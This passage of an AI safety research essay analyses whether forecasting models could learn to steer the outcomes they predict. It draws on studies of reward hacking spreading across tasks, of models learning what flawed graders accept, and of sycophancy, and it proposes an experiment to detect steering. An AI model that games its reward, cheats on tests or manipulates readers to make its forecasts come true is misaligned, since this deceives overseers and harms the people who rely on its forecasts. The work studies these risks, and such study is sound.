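Researchers have adapted novelty rewards to language models by rewarding novel answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that plain entropy regularization performs poorly when training reasoning models, and describes a method that gives extra reward for answers that have been rare so far and penalizes duplicate answers within a batch at test time. For the sound bank, a bonus for rare answers would give the same reward to a first forecast of 98% as to a first forecast of 7%. The learner could then reach 98% without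 passing through the poorly scoring forecasts in between, which it had to do when it explored by adding noise. Once it had tried 98% a few times, the better score could be enough to keep it making that forecast without the bonus.

### Rewards for influence

Some bonuses reward influence directly. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of its surroundings. It measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what follows. For a weather forecaster, it is zero. For the sound bank, whose chance of failure is 5% after a calm forecast and 98% after an alarming one, it is about 0.79 bits out of a possible 1 if the forecaster issues each kind equally often. With the gradual response q = 0.4 + 0.3p, alternating between forecasts of 0% and 100% gives only about 0.07 bits.

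Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to influence over other agents. An agent's reward was αe + βc, where e is the ordinary game reward and c is the influence reward. To calculate c, the agent considers other actions it could have taken and works out how another agent would probably have responded to each. The average of these responses is how the other agent would be expected to behave if it didn't know the first agent's action. The influence reward is the KL divergence between the other agent's response to the actual action and this average.

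They tested the influence reward in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents collect apples. Each agent can gain in the short run by acting selfishly, but all do better if they cooperate. Agents with the influence reward eventually earned significantly more as a group than agents without it. In Harvest, the standard agents barely learned. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a nearby agent could tell from its movement that there was an apple the nearby agent could not see.

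The bank forecaster would earn this reward for steering whether or not steering improved its accuracy. Suppose the forecaster issues an alarming forecast 1% of the time, and treat the bank's failure or survival as the depositors' response. An alarming forecast earns an influence reward of about 2.7, while a calm one earns almost nothing. If the forecaster raised alarms half the time, each alarming forecast would earn only about 0.57, because depositors' average behaviour would already reflect the alarms. The reward is largest when steering is rarest, which is when the accuracy score has the least effect, according to the sampling argument. The reward also gives the forecaster a reason to keep varying its forecasts, which the accuracy score doesn't.

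To compute the influence reward, an agent has to know how others will respond. In the first experiments, Jaques and colleagues got this information from the other agents' own networks. They later gave each agent a separate network that learned to predict the others' actions by watching them, and the influence reward still helped. A developer who used this method with a forecaster would have to train a model of its readers. A forecaster that plans needs the same kind of model to steer outcomes without trial and error.

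In 2021 Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues applied a similar measure to physical objects. Simulated robot arms received extra reward for reaching situations in which their movements could affect an object, and they learned manipulation tasks from less experience. An arm waving in empty space gets varied observations but has no influence, so measuring influence shows where exploring is worthwhile. A forecaster with the same bonus would explore more on questions where readers respond to its forecasts and less on the weather.

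Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. They thought this less likely when agents influenced each other through messages, because listeners train only on their own reward and can ignore messages that don't help them. In their experiments, agents whose behaviour changed more in response to messages also earned more reward. They added that repeated contact discourages lying, because a dishonest speaker loses its influence, but that one-off encounters might not.

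Self-fulfilling forecasts weaken that protection even when contact is repeated. A depositor who ignores a newspaper's warning about a bank loses money if enough others believe it, so depositors have reason to heed the warning even if the bank was sound before it. The bank's failure then gives them a reason to trust the next warning.

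## Steering that was never reinforced

Suppose a developer trains a forecaster only on resolved questions, freezes its parameters and then lets a newspaper print its forecasts. No forecast could change an outcome during training, so no reward favoured steering. However, a trained model also does things that no reward reinforced, such as answering a new kind of question. The absence of steering samples in training therefore does not guarantee that the forecaster will not steer once people read its forecasts.

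Hudson lists this move from historical data to a live setting among the routes to steering. Three mechanisms could cause it.

| Mechanism | What the model brings from training | Why it might steer after release |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of seeking the score | A general tendency to work out what will score well | A forecast can now improve the score by changing the outcome |
| Planning from general knowledge | Knowledge of how people react to forecasts | Steering serves some goal the model has |
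| Self-supervised prediction | A habit of guessing the wider context of each missing word | It favours outputs that lead to text it finds likely |

Knowing how readers react doesn't give a model a reason to steer them. An accurate forecaster also needs that knowledge, to find a forecast that will still be right after people have read it. A habit of seeking a high score could provide the reason, so the knowledge and the habit would probably work together.

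### A habit of seeking the score

The essay *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", a model that chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward in the current episode. An episode is all the actions that share a reward, which for a forecaster could be one forecast. The essay distinguishes this model from one with a rote reward hack, such as writing the expected answer into the code whenever a test is faulty. A rote hack depends on familiar situations, and a forecaster trained on resolved questions has no rote hack that involves readers. A reward-seeker wouldn't need one, because it could work out what a new setting rewards.

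It is unclear what a reward-seeker does when nobody is rewarding it. Redwood Research also considers this ambiguous, but thinks the model might well act as though it were still in training, in case it is. A comment on the related essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that such a model would more likely than not behave in deployment much as it did in training.

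Acting as though training continued could make a forecaster honest. If its training questions had all already resolved, the best forecast in a similar episode is the accurate one. The forecaster gains from steering only if it expects its score to depend on what happens after people read the forecast.

Suppose a bank has an even chance of a run, and printing a 90% forecast would raise the chance to 90%. Let w be the probability, in the model's estimate, that its score will come from the live outcome, and 1 − w the probability that it will come from an outcome already on record. The average Brier loss for announcing 90% is:

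0.09w + 0.41(1 − w)

Announcing 50% loses 0.25 in either case, so steering lowers the expected loss only if w is above one half. If forecasts are either scored live or not scored at all, steering lowers the expected loss for any w above zero. A developer who regularly retrained the model on the results of its published forecasts would give it good evidence that w is high.

Training on resolved questions can't create a preference for score-seeking over honesty, because both produce the same forecasts on those questions. The preference would have to come from pretraining or from reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning would favour score-seeking. In the model, a rollout either reasons about reward or relies on skills specific to one kind of task, and improvements on one kind of task partly carry over to others.

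In simulations, reasoning about reward could start out very rare and still take over if it earned more reward than the local skills and carried over between tasks at least as well. The rarer it was at first, the more kinds of task it needed to take over. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a general habit that was rewarded in 100 settings grew 100 times as fast as a narrow one. If every improvement carries over in full, a habit that starts out 100 times rarer needs about 100 times as many kinds of task to spread in the same time.

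The essay warns against taking the details of its model seriously. The model assumes, for example, that every rollout either reasons about reward or doesn't, and no experiment has tested its predictions. But if the model is roughly right, a forecaster built from a language model already trained on many kinds of task could have the habit of reasoning about reward before its first forecasting question. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misalignment that is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a drive to perform well in training and evaluations. This is a judgement about a trend and doesn't include a rate that a developer could use for ε.

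### Recursive forecasting

Some researchers would like to use reward-seekers. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal on Redwood Research's blog, Arun (2026) imagines a model, Requiem, that was always rewarded in training soon after it answered. On questions that resolved within about a month, the reward measured accuracy. On questions that took longer, another model graded the answer immediately, so Requiem learned to write forecasts that looked impressive. Its three-month election forecast is more polished than its short-term ones and much less accurate.

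Requiem's polished reasoning is aimed at the grader, but it might also persuade readers if a newspaper printed it. This influence would not depend on the forecast's accuracy score, and it would be stronger on long-range questions, where readers have the most time to respond.

Arun proposes replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. On August 7, the developer asks the model what it will predict on September 7 about its October 7 forecast of the election. In September, the developer asks the model what it will predict in October, and rewards the August answer for matching the September one. In October, the model forecasts the election itself, and the developer rewards that forecast based on the November result. If the August model can foresee a mistake, the September model should be able to avoid it, so the best strategy at each step is to forecast the true result.

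The proposal assumes that the model cares about rewards that arrive soon and believes the developer will deliver them as described. The developer tells the model the rules and why unbiased forecasting is its best strategy. Arun hopes the method will work fairly well even before training under these rules, since the aim is to draw out an ability the model already has.

If recursive forecasting works without training, a model can change its forecasts because it understands how they will score, even if it has never been rewarded for doing so. The same model could act on a chance to influence an outcome the first time it had one. A developer who expects recursive forecasting to work this way can't also rely on the sampling argument to rule out steering by the same model.

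Arun therefore limits the proposal to forecasts that don't substantially affect how the question resolves. Private forecasts usually meet this condition, and so do weather forecasts. An election forecast might not, because voters may react to it.

In Arun's story of what could go wrong, several AI companies ask their forecasting system whether competitors will keep to cautious release schedules over the next six months. The system forecasts that most will speed up. Each company decides that slowing down alone is too risky, so they all speed up, and the forecast comes true mainly because the companies read it.

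An honest forecaster could cause a race by predicting one, if racing was a fixed point and the forecaster settled on it. A reward-seeker would also prefer some fixed points to others. Suppose a forecast of a 95% chance of racing makes a company race 95% of the time, and a forecast of 25% makes it race 25% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but their average Brier losses are 0.0475 and 0.1875. A reward-seeker would choose the 95% forecast because its loss is lower, even if it had no interest in which company won.

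The chain itself weakens this incentive, although the proposal doesn't claim that benefit. For example, a bank might have an even chance of a run by October, and a chain might have one forecast in August and another in September. If the August forecast is 50%, news during the month might move the chance to 30% or 70%, with equal probability. An honest September forecast would then differ from the August one by 20 points, for an August loss of 0.04. If an August forecast of 90% raises the chance to 90%, the news might move it to 85% or 95%, for a loss of 0.0025.

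Steering therefore saves the August forecaster 0.0375. It saves 0.16 over the whole chain, the same as for a single forecast, but the other 0.1225 goes to the September forecaster. A model that maximizes only its next reward has less than a quarter of the usual incentive to steer in August. In September, its reward depends on the event itself, so it has the full incentive to reduce any remaining uncertainty.

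A model that cooperated with its later copies would recover the whole gain. Arun considers this possible but thinks it would be hard to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly, unless the forecasts had a lot of influence. It would be easier if the model also acted in the world between forecasts. Arun mentions two remedies, which are to ask about a world without such forecasters and to build models that ignore how their predictions affect other agents. Both would need changes to fit this method.

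### Reward hacking that spreads to other tasks

No experiment has tested recursive forecasting, but researchers have tested whether models that learn to exploit one reward go on to exploit others. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles also cheated more on ordinary programming problems. The increase was largest in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where cheats rose from 4% to 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

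Fine-tuning on another model's cheats might explain some of this, because the model could have copied the attitude shown in its examples. That is less likely to be the full explanation, because Qwen3-8B cheated on only 3% of the programming problems after fine-tuning but on 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger penalty for cheating on the puzzles also reduced cheating elsewhere, from 38% to 15% on the programming problems and from 14% to 3% on a harder set of problems.

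Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards, because the models cheated differently on the two kinds of task. But both kinds involved code.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues found a similar effect beyond code. They trained a language model to exploit a reward model, a network that learns to imitate human preferences, and then tested it on other kinds of exploit. Training it only to game code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although no reward had favoured agreeing with users. The sycophancy benchmark checks whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. Training it only to be sycophantic raised the rate at which it gamed code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

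These figures compare the trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on code with sound tests might also have made the model somewhat more sycophantic, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of learning to cheat. The researchers also designed the training to search for exploits, which ordinary training doesn't do deliberately.

It is also uncertain whether one habit was behind both behaviours. Beigi and colleagues trained a classifier to detect exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A classifier trained on sycophancy detected excessively long answers well, but transfer to or from code gaming was weak, with scores of 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. If the exploits have little in common internally, a single habit of seeking the score is a less obvious explanation. But these results can't settle the question, because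 they come from the reward model's activity and not from that of the model that was cheating.

### Learning what the grader accepts

A model might learn how its reward works well before it exploits that knowledge often. To test this, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems. They based the reward on an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses, and used a complete set, which did not affect the reward, to check which solutions worked. They counted a solution as a cheat if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests and less than 10% of the complete ones.

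At each stage of training, they also showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked three questions about each one: whether it solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how a wrong solution could pass. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The knowledge score was the share of solutions for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

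The ability to judge correctness appeared at about step 27, followed by the ability to predict the tests at about step 47 and to explain the exploit at about step 103. The knowledge score passed 0.35 near step 124, and frequent cheating began about 40 steps after that, near step 164. The researchers defined frequent cheating as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive checks.

The length of this lead depends on the two thresholds, and the researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. Stronger evidence is that the knowledge score predicted later cheating even among checkpoints with similar current cheating rates. Among checkpoints where the model cheated less than 5% of the time, those with high scores reached an average cheating rate of 37% within 20 steps, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

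Beigi, Jin and Huang then switched the reward to the complete tests at step 180, when the model was cheating about 40% of the time. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the knowledge score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the flawed tests. The model was cheating frequently again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

Resolved questions are like the complete tests, because steering cannot increase the reward on them. These results suggest that a model that had already learned to steer would do so less after training on resolved questions, but would not lose what it had learned. If the developer later published its forecasts and resumed training on the outcomes, steering could return quickly.

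The results don't show that a model can exploit a reward without sampling the exploit, because the model was already cheating occasionally before step 164. One example of its reasoning includes a cheating solution at step 40. Rewards for those early cheats may have taught it what the tests accepted. When the researchers replaced the reward with random numbers, the knowledge score fell back from 0.74 to about 0.15, so the knowledge seems to have depended on a consistent reward.

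Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the highest knowledge score, 0.82, in a comparison of models of different sizes and families, but it cheated less than the other instruction-tuned models. The researchers think that safety training may have partly suppressed the cheating.

A developer could similarly ask a forecaster whether a forecast would be accurate if nobody read it, how it would score once people had read it, and what would cause the difference. A language model might give good answers even before any training on outcomes, because its pretraining text discusses self-fulfilling prophecies. In that case, the developer would need a warning sign other than better answers, such as the model increasingly bringing up readers' reactions when the prompt hasn't mentioned them.

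### Predictors that take account of their own effects

Steering might also arise in a system that doesn't seek reward. Steve Byrnes's *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) considers a system that learns by filling in missing parts of its data, as language models do, and whose inputs come to depend on its earlier outputs. For example, a researcher asks it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is" and then feeds it journal articles about whatever material it names.

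To predict the next word, the system has to guess the wider context, since even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. It might therefore compare whole continuations. If articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and articles about hematite are clear, the system might rate the continuation in which it answers "hematite" as more plausible. It would then be choosing its answer partly for the text that would follow it.

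The commenter interstice objected that this reasoning is inconsistent. If the answer is "pyrite", then some confusing article about pyrite will certainly follow, so the confusion is not evidence against the answer. A system that samples its answer from its own probabilities would not make this mistake.

The method of choosing the output does matter. Suppose a system gives pyrite a 60% chance and hematite 40%, with 1,000 equally likely continuations after "pyrite" but only 10 after "hematite". Each complete text that starts with "pyrite" then has a probability of 0.06%, and each that starts with "hematite" has a probability of 4%. A search for the most likely text would choose hematite, although sampling would choose pyrite 60% of the time. Similarly, a bank forecaster that searched for the most likely combination of forecast and consequences would favour forecasts with predictable consequences,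 even if no reward had ever depended on those consequences.

Byrnes accepted that the reasoning was illogical but expected practical systems to make such mistakes. When a system learns that a likely answer leads to an unlikely continuation, it should raise its estimate of the continuation. If it lowers its estimate of the answer instead, it has chosen its output based on the output's effects. Byrnes thought a system would get this right more often than chance, but saw no way to guarantee that it always would.

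interstice also argued that gradient descent would discourage manipulation, because it makes a manipulative phrase that is a poor prediction less likely, even if the phrase would make all the later words easier to predict. Byrnes replied that the behaviour would need no reward of its own. It could be a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns everywhere, including in the system's own effects, and choosing each word in light of the likely context.

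The reply shows how steering could arise without reinforcement, but the mechanism depends on a mistake that we have no particular reason to expect from training. The mechanism also doesn't predict a consistent direction. Byrnes changed his mind several times about what such a system would steer towards, and thought the most likely answer was inputs that were typical according to its own model, which for a sound bank could mean forecasting calm.

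Developers can reduce the risk by fixing the training data in advance or by clearing the system's memory between an output and any input that results from it. These measures stop the system from learning about its effects by experience. Byrnes thought it would be much harder to stop a capable system from working out that it has effects, for example by reading about how people use AI. He ended with a "homework problem", to test whether Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, behave this way, and nobody appears to have published an answer.

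### How much this takes from the sampling argument

The models that extended reward hacking to new tasks had all taken shortcuts in training and been reinforced for them. This suggests that a developer estimating ε for steering needs to count other kinds of reward hacking as well as steering forecasts, because rewarding a model for editing a test may also make it more likely to exploit a forecasting score.

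Training on resolved questions can also offer such shortcuts. A forecaster that finds a leaked answer through its search tool gets a high score, and training on that score could strengthen a general habit of looking for easy ways to score well. If so, blocking leaks would reduce the risk of steering after release, even though using a leaked answer doesn't influence events.

Steering is also more complex than the behaviors the experiments tested. A model that memorizes visible tests needs only the information in its prompt, and a sycophantic model only has to agree. A steering forecaster has to recognize that people will read its forecast, predict how they will react, and be willing to give a forecast that would be wrong if they didn't react. Evidence that models carry simple shortcuts from one task to another is therefore weaker evidence that they would start steering.

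### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a forecaster only on resolved questions and then tested it with a way to influence the outcome. Researchers could run this test with simulated banks, much as in the earlier proposal for sampling models before any training on outcomes. Again, the accurate forecast and the best-scoring one should be far apart.

The earlier response q = 0.2 + 0.6p works well because 50% is the only accurate forecast, but forecasts of 0% and 100% score best. If the researchers also set the chance of a run at 50% when nobody reads the forecast, an honest forecaster would say 50% whether or not a newspaper prints it.

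Each bank would appear in four prompts that vary whether the newspaper will print the forecast and whether anyone will score it. Steering improves the score only when the forecast is both printed and scored. A model that gives extreme forecasts in all four versions is overconfident, perhaps because of how GRPO scaled its rewards. A model that gives them only when the forecast is both printed and scored is probably seeking the score. If it gives them whenever the forecast is printed, scored or not, it may be acting as though training continued, or it may have some other reason to influence readers.

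The researchers would freeze each model before testing so that it couldn't learn from the test, and would compare models with several different training histories to the starting model.

| Training before the test | What more steering than in the starting model would suggest |
|---|---|
| Resolved questions only | Training on outcomes can produce steering without ever rewarding it |
| Code with exploitable tests, then resolved questions | Shortcuts learned elsewhere carry over to forecasting, if the group below steers less |
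| Code with sound tests, then resolved questions | Reinforcement learning in general makes steering more likely |
| Simulated banks that respond to forecasts | Ordinary reinforcement works, and the test can detect it |

Half of the prompts would state the response formula, and the rest would only describe the bank and its depositors. The researchers could also tell each model to get the best possible score. A model that still answered 50% when given both the formula and this instruction would lack the ability to steer, so its honesty in the main test would be little evidence about its motives.

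If steering rose from 1% of forecasts to 3%, about 770 forecasts from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also need several training runs for each history, because runs with identical settings can differ widely in when cheating becomes common.

Researchers could then resume training, with rewards that depended on the simulated banks, and count the steps until steering became common. Even if no model steered while frozen, the group that had practised exploiting code tests might then learn to steer in far fewer steps than the others. That would mean its earlier training had made steering easier to discover.
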